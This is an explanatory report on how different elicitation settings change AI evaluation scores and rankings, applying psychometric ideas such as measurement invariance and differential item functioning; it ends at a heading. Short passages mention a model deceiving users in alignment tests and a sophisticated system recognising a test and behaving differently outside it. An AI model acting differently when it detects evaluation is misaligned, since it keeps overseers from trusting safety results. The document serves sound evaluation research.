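# Comparing AI models on capability and safety evaluations when each needs different elicitation

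## What is elicitation, and how can it change which model scores higher?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives a model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of tasks the model completed. That number depends on both the model and the evaluator's choices, including how to word the instructions, which tools the model can use, and how much time and how many tries it gets. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by making these choices well and sometimes by training it further.

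*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), calls each question or task in an evaluation an item and each attempt at an item a trial. An item may be a multiple-choice question that the model answers in one go, or a job of many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. For a job of many steps, the model needs a scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its work. A scaffold can be a simple loop in which the model writes a command and the software runs it and shows the model the output, repeating until the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget.

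A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives or flatters its users. Danger and misalignment don't always occur together. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a model that obediently helps a malicious user and, conversely, one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful. Ability and tendency are hard to separate exactly. When a model refuses to write attack code, the refusal reflects a tendency, but a capability test gives it the same zero as a model that doesn't know how to write the code.

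### What an elicitation setting contains

An elicitation setting is the combination of prompt (the text the model receives), scaffold, tools and budget that an evaluator uses to test a model.

| Part of the setting | How it can move a score |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | A clearer instruction can prevent a misreading of the task or an unnecessary refusal. |
| Answer format | A model that knows the answer still loses the point if the grading software cannot read its reply. |
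| Tools | With a Python interpreter, a model can calculate what it would otherwise have to work out in text. |
| Scaffold | The software can request a plan, shorten old notes or prompt the model to check its work. |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before the answer usually raises scores, at a higher cost. |
| Token budget | A cap on the text a model reads and writes can stop a careful model before it finishes. |
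| Number of attempts | The evaluator may average over attempts, or count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. |
| Safeguards | With safeguards on, refusals can hide an ability. |
| Fine-tuning | Further training can teach a model to use its tools or follow the required format. |

Elicitation also has less visible parts. NAAIMES warns that companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, because they allow it different amounts of text or run it at lower numerical precision.

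Allowing a model more attempts at each item can raise its score considerably. A model that solves an item on 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five. Extra attempts don't help on items the model always fails, so the gain depends on how its failures are spread across items. The independent evaluator METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Counting the best of several attempts would have raised its score only on the inconsistent tasks. A model with the same average but more erratic results would gain more.

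The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this kind of unevenness is common. AISI's paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting that works well for one model will work well for the next.

### Why a capability score is usually a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may come from the test setup rather than a lack of ability. METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting capabilities sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Some are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Others look like real limits, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. In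 between are tradeoffs, where a change that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, a very careful model might need to work faster on long tasks but stay careful on short ones. METR presented these categories as informed guesses from experience and had not tested whether failures really cluster this way, but they explain why a score of zero can reflect either a fixable problem or a real limit.

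The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a given setting and the score it could get with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it directly because the best possible setting is unknown. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. Their main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and the jump is extreme, but even a smaller jump would show that the first score understated what the model could do.

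Researchers now often warn that their own results may understate what models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies how much models gain from larger budgets at test time. It uses a single scaffold and describes its results as "a conservative lower bound" on what models can achieve with such budgets.

A model's score is a lower bound on its capability only if its successes were genuine. The score can be too high if the model made lucky guesses, saw the answers in training, or found a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can also inflate it by tuning the prompt on the same items that produce the final result. The bound applies only to the tasks in the test and isn't guaranteed to hold for messier work outside it.

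Alignment scores don't bound anything in this way. Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of test conversations. Another prompt might bring out more deception or less, and the prompt with the highest rate isn't obviously the "best" one. A bad act in a test proves that the model can act badly under those conditions, but good conduct proves much less because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

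### Two models, two scaffolds

Lower bounds on two models' capabilities are not enough to rank them. If model A can do at least 62% of a test and model B at least 55%, either could be more capable. The following example uses invented numbers to show how changing only the scaffold can reverse which model scores higher.

| | Simple loop | Planning scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 66% | +4 |
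| Model B | 55% | 74% | +19 |
| A's lead over B | +7 | −8 | −15 |

In the simple loop, A scores seven points higher than B. With the planning scaffold, which prompts the model for a plan before its first command and keeps that plan in view, B scores eight points higher than A, though neither model has changed. Perhaps A already plans without prompting, so the scaffold adds little, while B starts too quickly and loses track of the task unless it is held to a plan.

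Now suppose instead that the planning scaffold had added ten points to each model. A would have scored 72% and B 65%, and A would still have led by seven. Any gain that both models share drops out of the comparison:

A's new lead = A's old lead − (B's gain − A's gain).

The quantity in brackets is the model-by-setting interaction, or how much more a change of setting helps one model than the other. Here it is 15 points. The ranking reverses only if the interaction exceeds the old lead. If B had gained only nine points, it would have reached 64% and A would have stayed ahead by two points.

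A bigger test would not solve the problem. With 1,000 independent items, the standard error of each score is only about 1.5 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is far smaller, but the evaluator would only become more certain of two contradictory rankings. Averaging each model's scores across the two scaffolds doesn't solve it either. The averages are 64% for A and 64.5% for B, a near tie that neither scaffold produced and that would shift if the evaluator included a third scaffold.

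The invented scaffolds resemble real ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in a basic loop that generates one command at a time. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle with using tools and acting as agents, so the researchers gave them other scaffolds. In o1's scaffold, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and rates all six. The software then runs the top-rated command. This change was sensible, but GPT-4o ran in the basic loop, so comparing one score for each model cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

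### Ranking, danger thresholds and progress

How much damage this does depends on what somebody wants the score for.

Elicitation can change which model ranks first only if the models' elicitation gaps differ. If the planning scaffold is the best known setting for both A and B, then in the simple loop A's gap is 4 points and B's is 19, and the 15-point difference is enough to put the wrong model first. If both gaps had been 19 points, both scores would have been far too low, but the ranking would have been right. A common prompt and scaffold do not guarantee equal gaps. For this reason, NAAIMES says that evaluators should always grade outputs by the same criteria, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

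Errors from weak elicitation don't cancel out in this way when a developer checks a single model against a danger threshold. For example, a developer might promise stronger security for any model that scores 70% or more on a test of hacking skill. In the simple loop, both A and B score below 70%, so the developer concludes that neither needs the extra protection. But B would have scored 74% with the planning scaffold. Testing A and B the same way doesn't correct this error, because it depends only on the gap between B's scores in the two setups.

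This use also requires an upper bound on capability, which a lower bound cannot provide. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot provide an upper bound on capability, though they accept that for misuse by people, evaluators need only get more out of a model than an attacker could. That is easier, but still difficult if the attacker is a state or the model's weights are public. As a partial remedy, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to the measured score to cover what later improvements might unlock. A uniform margin is unreliable when elicitation is uneven, because five points would be ample for A but too small for B, which at 60% would still appear safely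 below the threshold.

Tracking progress means comparing models released at different times, usually with different scaffolds. A constant elicitation gap lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, but a gap that widens or narrows from one generation of models to the next makes the slope wrong. Suppose B came out a year after A. B scores seven points lower than A if both are tested in the simple loop, and eight points higher if both use the planning scaffold. If the evaluator tested A in the loop and adopted the planning scaffold in time for B, the score rises by twelve. The scores fit two explanations of that rise equally well. Either the scaffold added four points, as it does for A, and the better model added eight, or the scaffold added nineteen, as it does for B, and the model got worse by seven.

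METR faces this choice with every release. It reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small set of development tasks. Keeping an old scaffold for consistency could understate the abilities of newer models that work better in another, while changing it mixes scaffold improvements into the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. At the seven-month pace, a scaffold that lengthened one model's horizon by half would look like about four months of progress.

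For some purposes, an evaluator may want a score that reflects both the model and its scaffold, since people use models with the best scaffolds they have. For other purposes, combining the two spoils the comparison. If models need different elicitation, when do their scores on dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations mean the same thing, and which comparisons can those scores support?

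## When does a test score mean the same thing for different test takers?

Psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological and educational tests, has dealt with this question for decades. A test can work differently for different groups, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. For example, one item on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test that doctors use to look for signs of dementia, asks the patient to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts". Borsboom (2006) observes in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* that the Spanish version, "no hay peros que valgan", is so much easier to repeat that it is almost a different item. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker with equally healthy minds therefore have different chances of earning the point.

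Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the definition that most later work uses, and credits it to the psychometrician Mellenbergh:

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ) for every group g.

Here X is the response to an item (or to a whole test), θ is the latent trait, such as ability, and g is the group. The left side is the probability of response x for a test taker in group g with trait level θ. If the equation holds, knowing the group doesn't help us predict the response once we know θ. In AI evaluation, a group might be a family of models that need similar prompts, or one model in one elicitation setting.

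The definition allows groups to differ by any amount in θ itself. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. Without invariance, two groups may have equal scores but differ in the trait, or the reverse. Invariance also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but fail to be when the analyst also splits each sex by age. Invariance doesn't prove that θ is the trait named in the test's title, since a test can measure the wrong thing equally well in every group.

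Nobody observes θ, so nobody can check the equation directly. Checking it takes a model of how the trait produces responses.

### The factor model and the four levels of invariance

For items with graded scores, say points out of 100, the usual choice is the factor model:

x = τ + λθ + ε.

The intercept τ is the expected score at θ = 0, which analysts usually set at the average of a reference group. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises per unit of θ. The error ε covers everything else that affects the score on this item, including luck and any skill that only this item requires. Every item has its own intercept, loading and error variance. The levels of invariance differ in how many of these must match across groups, and each level keeps the requirements of the level above it in the table.

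| Level | What must match across groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same trait | Nothing across groups yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How the trait varies with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Also the groups' averages on the trait |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same, and in Meredith's view individuals as well |

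Suppose that in group A an item follows x = 50 + 10θ + ε, where θ is ability. If the loading (the coefficient on θ) is 5 in group B, metric invariance fails. Test takers with θ = 0 average 50 points in both groups, but those with θ = 2 average 70 in A and 60 in B. A ten-point rise corresponds to one unit of ability in A and two in B.

Now let B have the right loading but an intercept of 40. Scalar invariance fails, and members of B lose ten points at every level of ability. A researcher can still study how much ability rises with a year of training, because the lost points are the same before and after. Comparing the groups' averages is another matter. With equal loadings, the gap between them is

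A's mean − B's mean = (τ_A − τ_B) + λ(A's mean θ − B's mean θ).

The first term comes from how the test works and the second from a real difference in ability, but the raw scores give only their sum.

Strict invariance matters most when people use scores to make decisions about individuals. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 60. Scores in both groups follow x = 50 + 10θ + ε with normally distributed errors, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in A and 15 in B. Among applicants with θ = 0, about 2% in A reach the cut-off, compared with 25% in B. Among those with θ = 2, about 98% in A reach it, compared with 75% in B. The noisier measurement helps weak applicants and hurts strong ones, even though the average score at each ability is the same in both groups. For this kind of reason, Meredith calls strict invariance "essential" for people who use tests in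 practice.

Meredith analyzed the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests. Three factors with the same loadings described both sexes, but the model fitted well only if some intercepts and error variances could differ between them. When Meredith pooled everyone and left sex out, the model needed a fourth factor, which was "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". An analyst who ignored the groups could therefore mistake a difference between them for a fourth ability.

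### Items that are simply right or wrong

Many items allow only a pass or a fail. Item response theory models the probability of a pass, and its two-parameter model is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a test taker passes half the time. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. As Leitgöb and colleagues note, discrimination corresponds to the loading in the factor model and difficulty to the intercept, though a higher intercept makes an item easier. When a or b differs between groups, psychometricians say the item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

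On an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, a model with ability θ = 0 has a 50% chance of passing. If an unsuitable prompt, such as one that describes the answer format confusingly, raises the difficulty to b = 1, the same model's chance falls to 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%. A less able model, with θ = −1, would also have a 27% chance with the good prompt. From this item alone, an evaluator can't tell whether a low pass rate is due to the model's ability or the prompt.

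More items help only if the prompt affects them unequally. The next table applies the formula to three items, all with a = 1.

| | Easy item (b = −1) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0, good prompt | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Ability −1, good prompt | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Ability 0, prompt makes every item harder by 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Ability 0, prompt makes only the medium item harder by 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |

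No single ability produces the three pass rates in the last row with the original difficulties. The second and third rows, however, are identical because the model contains only the difference θ − b, so adding one to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting one from ability. Analysing the item responses therefore cannot reveal a handicap that affects every item equally. Evidence of such a handicap has to come from elsewhere, such as running the same AI model with another prompt, where the evaluator can assume that ability has stayed the same.

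The same amount of bias also lowers some test takers' scores more than others'. Raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the score of a model with θ = 0 by 23 percentage points, but a model with θ = 3 drops by only 7, from 95% to 88%. A change in discrimination can raise some scores and lower others. If a falls from 1 to 0.5 while b stays at 0, a test taker with θ = 2 drops from 88% to 73%, while one with θ = −2 rises from 12% to 27%.

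For pass-or-fail items, the table of levels overstates what scalar invariance permits. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance permits comparing trait averages when items have several ordered grades, but not when they are only right or wrong. A pass doesn't show how far the test taker exceeded the cut-off, so an analyst can't estimate the size of the errors separately. A related result from Meredith assumes that each item has a hidden continuous performance, driven by one trait plus normally distributed error, and that the test taker passes whenever it exceeds a cut-off. Under these assumptions, the curves relating ability to the chance of passing are the same in every group only if the hidden performances meet the strict level.

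### How much invariance is enough?

Meredith asks for strict invariance when tests are used for practical decisions, but accepts less for science, where even unequal loadings can be informative if a theory explains them. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in *Measurement Invariance*, treat strict invariance as necessary for any comparison of a trait across countries. Most applied researchers test only up to scalar invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that unequal error variances do not directly affect comparisons of averages or associations on the latent trait.

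Strict invariance doesn't guarantee everything a practitioner might want either. The definition starts from the trait and asks about the score, whereas a psychologist with a test result in hand starts from the score and wants to know the trait. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out when two people from different groups with the same total score also have the same expected trait level. Besides scalar invariance, this requires equal group averages on the trait and equal reliability, ω, which is the share of the variance in total scores that the trait explains. If the reference group averages zero on the trait and the other group averages κ, the gap in expected trait between two people with the same score is

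κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C,

where ω₁ is the reliability in the reference group, ω₂ the reliability in the other group, and C the distance of the score from the reference group's average, converted to units of the trait. The reason is that a noisy score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's trait lies between the score and the average of the person's group. With κ = 1 and a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, people with identical scores still differ by 0.2 in expected trait.

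Sočan applied the formula to a ten-item questionnaire on psychological resilience that had passed the test for scalar invariance. More educated people averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher in resilience. The questionnaire's reliability was 0.79 for them and 0.84 for less educated people. Below a total score of about 33 out of 40, a more educated person was likely to be slightly more resilient than a less educated person with the same score. Above 33, the more educated person was likely to be slightly less resilient. At the less educated group's average, the gap is only about 0.07 standard deviations, and a more reliable test would shrink it further. But the conflict between the two directions is general. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in 1995 that measurement invariance and prediction invariance can both hold only under restrictive conditions.

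Borsboom objects to fixed requirements because exact invariance requires two parameters to be equal, which almost never happens. With enough data, a significance test will flag nearly every item in every test, so it is more useful to know whether the bias is big enough to matter for a particular purpose. For comparing group averages, that depends on the effect the researcher is looking for. A bias a tenth the size of the expected difference does little harm. But if the theory predicts only that the groups will differ, even a tiny bias can produce a difference.

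Bias may not matter at all for studying relations within each group. A researcher could use a test that favours one language to measure how alcohol affects cognition among Spanish speakers and, separately, among English speakers. Borsboom makes an exception for bias that comes from a second trait. The item "What state are we in?" seems to depend on education as well as cognitive health. Since education varies among Spanish speakers too, the item can mislead a doctor who compares two of them.

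Biases in individual items can also cancel out in the total score. Five research teams analysed the same Mini-Mental State data and agreed that four of its 21 items were biased, three in favour of English speakers and one in favour of Spanish speakers. They disagreed about twelve others. The total score was still almost unbiased, and deleting the four agreed items could have made it more biased by upsetting the balance. That is good enough for comparing the two groups' averages, but it doesn't help an individual whom the test misdiagnoses. Borsboom therefore sees little room for compromise when selecting individuals and recommends using the available test with the least bias. For comparing group averages, Borsboom requires only research into invariance, so that the size of any bias is known.

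### Partial invariance

Full invariance rarely holds in survey research. The standard compromise is partial invariance, which Leitgöb and colleagues trace to Byrne and colleagues (1989) and to Steenkamp and Baumgartner (1998), who suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. These items put the groups on a common scale, and every other item can have its own parameters in each group. A few studies have found partial invariance insufficient for comparing averages, while a detailed simulation by Pokropek and colleagues (2019) found that it works under a range of conditions.

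It is hard to know which items are invariant. Suppose a test has five items, all with λ = 10. Group B averages the same as group A on two of them and ten points lower on the other three. If the two are invariant, the groups are equally able and three items are biased against B. If the three are invariant, B is one unit less able and two items are biased in its favour. Both accounts fit the averages perfectly. Treating the majority as invariant assumes that bias is rare, which the scores can't confirm. *Comparing Methods for Adjusting Partial Invariance* (2021) states that correctly specified partial invariance removes the bias, but flagging the wrong items can add more.

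Newer methods make different assumptions about the pattern of bias between groups. Bayesian approximate invariance lets every parameter differ a little between groups, with the differences centred on zero, and works best when many small biases cancel out. The alignment method looks for a solution in which most parameters match and a few differ a lot. Simulations can show how each method performs when its assumption is true, but researchers choose which pattern of bias to simulate. Real data with only a handful of items seldom provide enough evidence to tell which pattern is right.

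### Is invariance necessary at all?

The sharpest public dispute concerns surveys of values across countries. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that when a survey fails an invariance test, researchers are too quick to conclude that people in different countries understood the questions differently. They contend that a main cause of these failures is the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, such as a rating from one to ten. When a country's average is close to either end of the scale, its answers have little room to vary, and the relations between items change even if everyone understood the questions alike. They also find that failing the test makes no difference to how national scores relate to other variables of interest.

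The two-parameter model shows how such an artefact can arise. With a = 1 and b = 0, the chance of passing rises by about 25 percentage points per unit of ability around θ = 0, but by only 4.5 points around θ = 3, where the curve flattens towards 100%. An analyst who fits one straight line to an average group and another to a very able group will find loadings that differ more than fivefold, although both groups follow the same curve. Meredith described this possibility in 1993.

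In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of the Welzel group's main arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel's group treats a values score like a price index, which adds up its components. On that view no latent trait causes the answers, so there is nothing for them to measure invariantly. Meuleman and colleagues argue that the group gives too little theoretical support for treating values this way. Welzel's group stood by its position in *Against the Mainstream* and offered a mathematical proof that distance between group averages on closed-ended scales produces non-invariance.

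The artefact is real, so a failed invariance test is weak evidence that people misunderstood the questions. The averages may still not be comparable, because replacing the straight line with a suitable curve can remove the artefact and leave other biases in place. Checking how scores relate to outside variables can also miss bias. Across fifty countries, national scores could correlate strongly with wealth or democracy even if the test overstated one country's score by enough to put it above its neighbour, so the correlation alone doesn't justify ranking those two countries.

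Some psychometricians go further and deny that valid comparisons require invariance at all. Full scalar invariance implies that no item gives a group an advantage beyond its overall lead. Statisticians in other fields don't require this. A drug has a well-defined average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and likewise two groups have a well-defined average gap over a fixed set of items. Dropping the items that violate invariance changes what the test measures. With three groups, it can also mean comparing A with B on one set of items and A with C on another. These critics would rather keep all the items and treat the variation in the gap across items as extra uncertainty. For example, if the gap between two groups has a standard deviation of 10 points across 25 items, and those items are treated as a sample of many similar ones, the average gap has an extra standard error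 of about 2 points (10/√25).

This is a good way to describe performance on a given test, but the average includes every handicap. Suppose the word problems in a mathematics exam use difficult English, and pupils who are still learning the language lose points on them. The gap in exam scores is real, but it is a gap in *mathematics* only if reading difficult English is part of the skill the exam should measure. Evaluators can't settle that with an invariance test. They face the same decision about a model that scores poorly on a hacking test because it mishandles one scaffold's command format. If an attacker could fix the format in an afternoon, the lost points have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

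## How do analysts find test items that favour one group?

Before evaluators can decide whether a model's lost points should count against it, they have to find the items where it loses them. Raw pass rates can't show which items unfairly favour one group, because a more able group also passes fair items more often. Psychometricians call a real difference in ability between groups "impact". Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tries to separate impact from problems with individual items by comparing only test takers of similar ability.

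Total scores can mislead analysts about whether a test's items are biased. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, describes a test about homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable, on which men's and women's total scores differed significantly although the items showed no bias. It also describes a simulated data set in which two groups had exactly the same distribution of total scores even though some items were biased against one of them.

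The analyst chooses a focal group, which the test might put at a disadvantage, and a reference group to compare it with. The analyst then matches test takers on ability, usually by total score, and compares the matched groups' success on each item. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the analyst passes the items that still show a difference to subject experts. In AI evaluation, the reference group might be models from the company that wrote the scaffold, and the focal group models from other companies.

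### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The odds of passing an item are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds is a(θ − b), a straight line in ability. DIF is the gap between the two groups' lines, which Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write as

difference in log odds at ability θ = δ + γθ.

If γ is zero, the DIF is uniform, and the item favours the same group by the same odds ratio at every ability. *DIF*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, gives an example in which a test taker with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of passing in the reference group (odds of about 2.7 to 1) and a 50% chance in the focal group (even odds). If γ isn't zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the advantage grows, shrinks or switches to the other group as ability rises. For example, a scaffold that demands long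 written plans could hinder weak models and help strong ones.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published this method in 1959 for studies of disease. In its testing version, the analyst sorts test takers by total score. At each score level k, A and B are the numbers in the reference group who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same counts for the focal group, and N is everyone at that level. The common odds ratio is

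α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) ÷ Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ).

Here is an invented item with only two score levels. A real analysis would have many more.

| | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| High scorers | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

For the low scorers, AD/N is 20 × 30 / 80 = 7.5 and BC/N is 20 × 10 / 80 = 2.5. For the high scorers, the same quantities are 4.5 and 1.5. So α = (7.5 + 4.5) / (2.5 + 1.5) = 3. At the same score level, members of the reference group have three times the odds of passing. The gap in pass rates is 25 percentage points for low scorers (50% against 25%) and 15 for high scorers (90% against 75%), but the odds ratio is 3 at both levels, so the DIF is uniform.

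If the item worked the same way for both groups, we would expect about 48 passes in the reference group, given how many people passed at each level, but there were 56. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares this excess with the variation expected by chance and gives a chi-square statistic of about 7.3 (p ≈ 0.007).

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale of difficulty by calculating −2.35 ln α. For this item, that gives −2.35 × 1.099 ≈ −2.58, and the minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the ETS cut-offs. Items are in category A if their value is below 1.0 in size or not significantly different from zero. They are in category C if their value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0 in size. All other items are in category B. Values of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to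 odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9.

An odds ratio of 3 is therefore large by ETS standards, but with 160 test takers the item only just qualifies for category C. The standard error on the ETS scale is about 0.9, so the item's value of −2.58 is about 1.7 standard errors beyond −1.0, just over the 1.64 required by a one-sided 5% test. With half as many test takers, an item with the same odds ratio would not qualify. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

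### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

The Mantel–Haenszel ratio is an average over score levels, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose that 25% of low scorers and 75% of high scorers in the reference group pass an item, while half of the focal group passes at both levels. This could happen if a confusing answer format left the focal group guessing on a yes-or-no question. With 40 test takers from each group at each level, the odds ratio is 1/3 for low scorers and 3 for high scorers. The common odds ratio is exactly 1, so the item looks fair.

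Logistic regression can catch this. For each item, the analyst fits

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG,

where P is the chance of passing, X is the total score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If β₃, the group-by-ability term, is zero, then β₂, the group term, measures uniform DIF. A non-zero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. With X = 0 for low scorers and X = 1 for high scorers, the item in the table gives β₂ = −ln 3 ≈ −1.1 and β₃ = 0, which agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel result. The coin-toss item gives β₃ = −ln 9 ≈ −2.2, because the total score predicts success in the reference group but not in the focal group.

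Both methods use total score as a substitute for ability. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (2010) warns that when groups differ greatly in true proficiency, people with the same observed score may not be well matched, so fair items can look biased. Equal scores can correspond to different expected trait levels in the two groups, as with Sočan's resilience questionnaire.

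The item response likelihood-ratio test estimates ability together with the item parameters. The analyst fits the two-parameter model to both groups twice. In both fits, the anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be fair, have the same parameters in each group and so hold the groups on a common scale. In the first fit, the suspect item also has the same discrimination a and difficulty b in both groups. In the second, each group has its own a and b for that item. The test statistic is

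G² = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two fits. If the item is fair, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter, and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. If separate parameters raise the log-likelihood by 5, G² is 10 and p is again about 0.007. The price is a bigger sample. *Checking Equity* puts the requirement for one item response method at more than 500 test takers in each group. A 1992 simulation study, which *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes, found a sample of 200 acceptable only for an analyst looking for severe DIF.

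### From a flag to a verdict

Testing 100 fair items at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × its rank / the number of items, and flags every item up to that point. On a 100-item test, the procedure would still flag the item in the table only if it flagged at least 14 items in total.

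A flagged item may still be fair. On a Czech admission test for medical school, women did better than matched men on a question about childhood illnesses. The reviewers attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children, and the faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Zieky describes another way a fair item can be flagged. If a mathematics test is mostly algebra, matching on total score mainly matches people on algebra, so the few geometry questions can show DIF because the groups differ in geometry skill.

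Reviewers who explain a flag after the fact may be wrong. *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) contrasts studies of existing items with randomised studies of items that researchers write to test an explanation. AI evaluators can easily run such an experiment. If they suspect that an unusual file format explains a flag on a hacking task, they can change the format and run the task again.

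### The anchor problem

The matching is circular because Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression match people on a total score that includes the items being tested, and the likelihood-ratio test requires analysts to choose anchor items, which they assume favour neither group.

Wallin and Huang give an example in which using a biased item as the anchor makes fair items look biased. Five items have equal discriminations, and their DIF in favour of the focal group, in log odds, is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who uses the fifth item as the anchor forces its DIF to zero. The focal group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8 to compensate, and the DIF of the other four items becomes −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. The three fair items then appear biased against the focal group, and the most biased item appears fair. These estimates fit the responses exactly as well as the true values.

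The standard remedy is purification. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes items with high DIF from the matching score, and then repeats the analysis with the cleaner score. Other versions repeat these steps until the set of anchors, the items used for matching, stops changing. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies three rounds of purification to AI benchmark items. Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group but can make it worse when DIF in opposite directions balances out. The process can also settle on an unfair set of anchors, because a bad starting set can distort each later choice.

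*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) uses an invented test to show why the choice of anchor items matters. Pupils at the end of primary school or the start of secondary school take three arithmetic problems. Items 2 and 3 have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes. An analyst might anchor on items 2 and 3 because they are the majority, or on item 1, a plain subtraction, because curriculum experts consider it the only problem that both groups should find easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but with a fixed pass mark, half of one group passes under the first choice and about 10% under the second.

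Their real example resembles a change of elicitation setting. Two samples of 12-year-olds took the same 15 IQ test items, with 424 children using a computer and 572 using paper. The items looked the same on screen as on paper, but their relative difficulties changed. The items appeared to form three clusters, of seven, five and three items, within which relative difficulties stayed roughly the same. Analysts could use any of the clusters as the anchor, and their choice would change which items the computer would appear to have made harder.

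### Methods that need no known anchors

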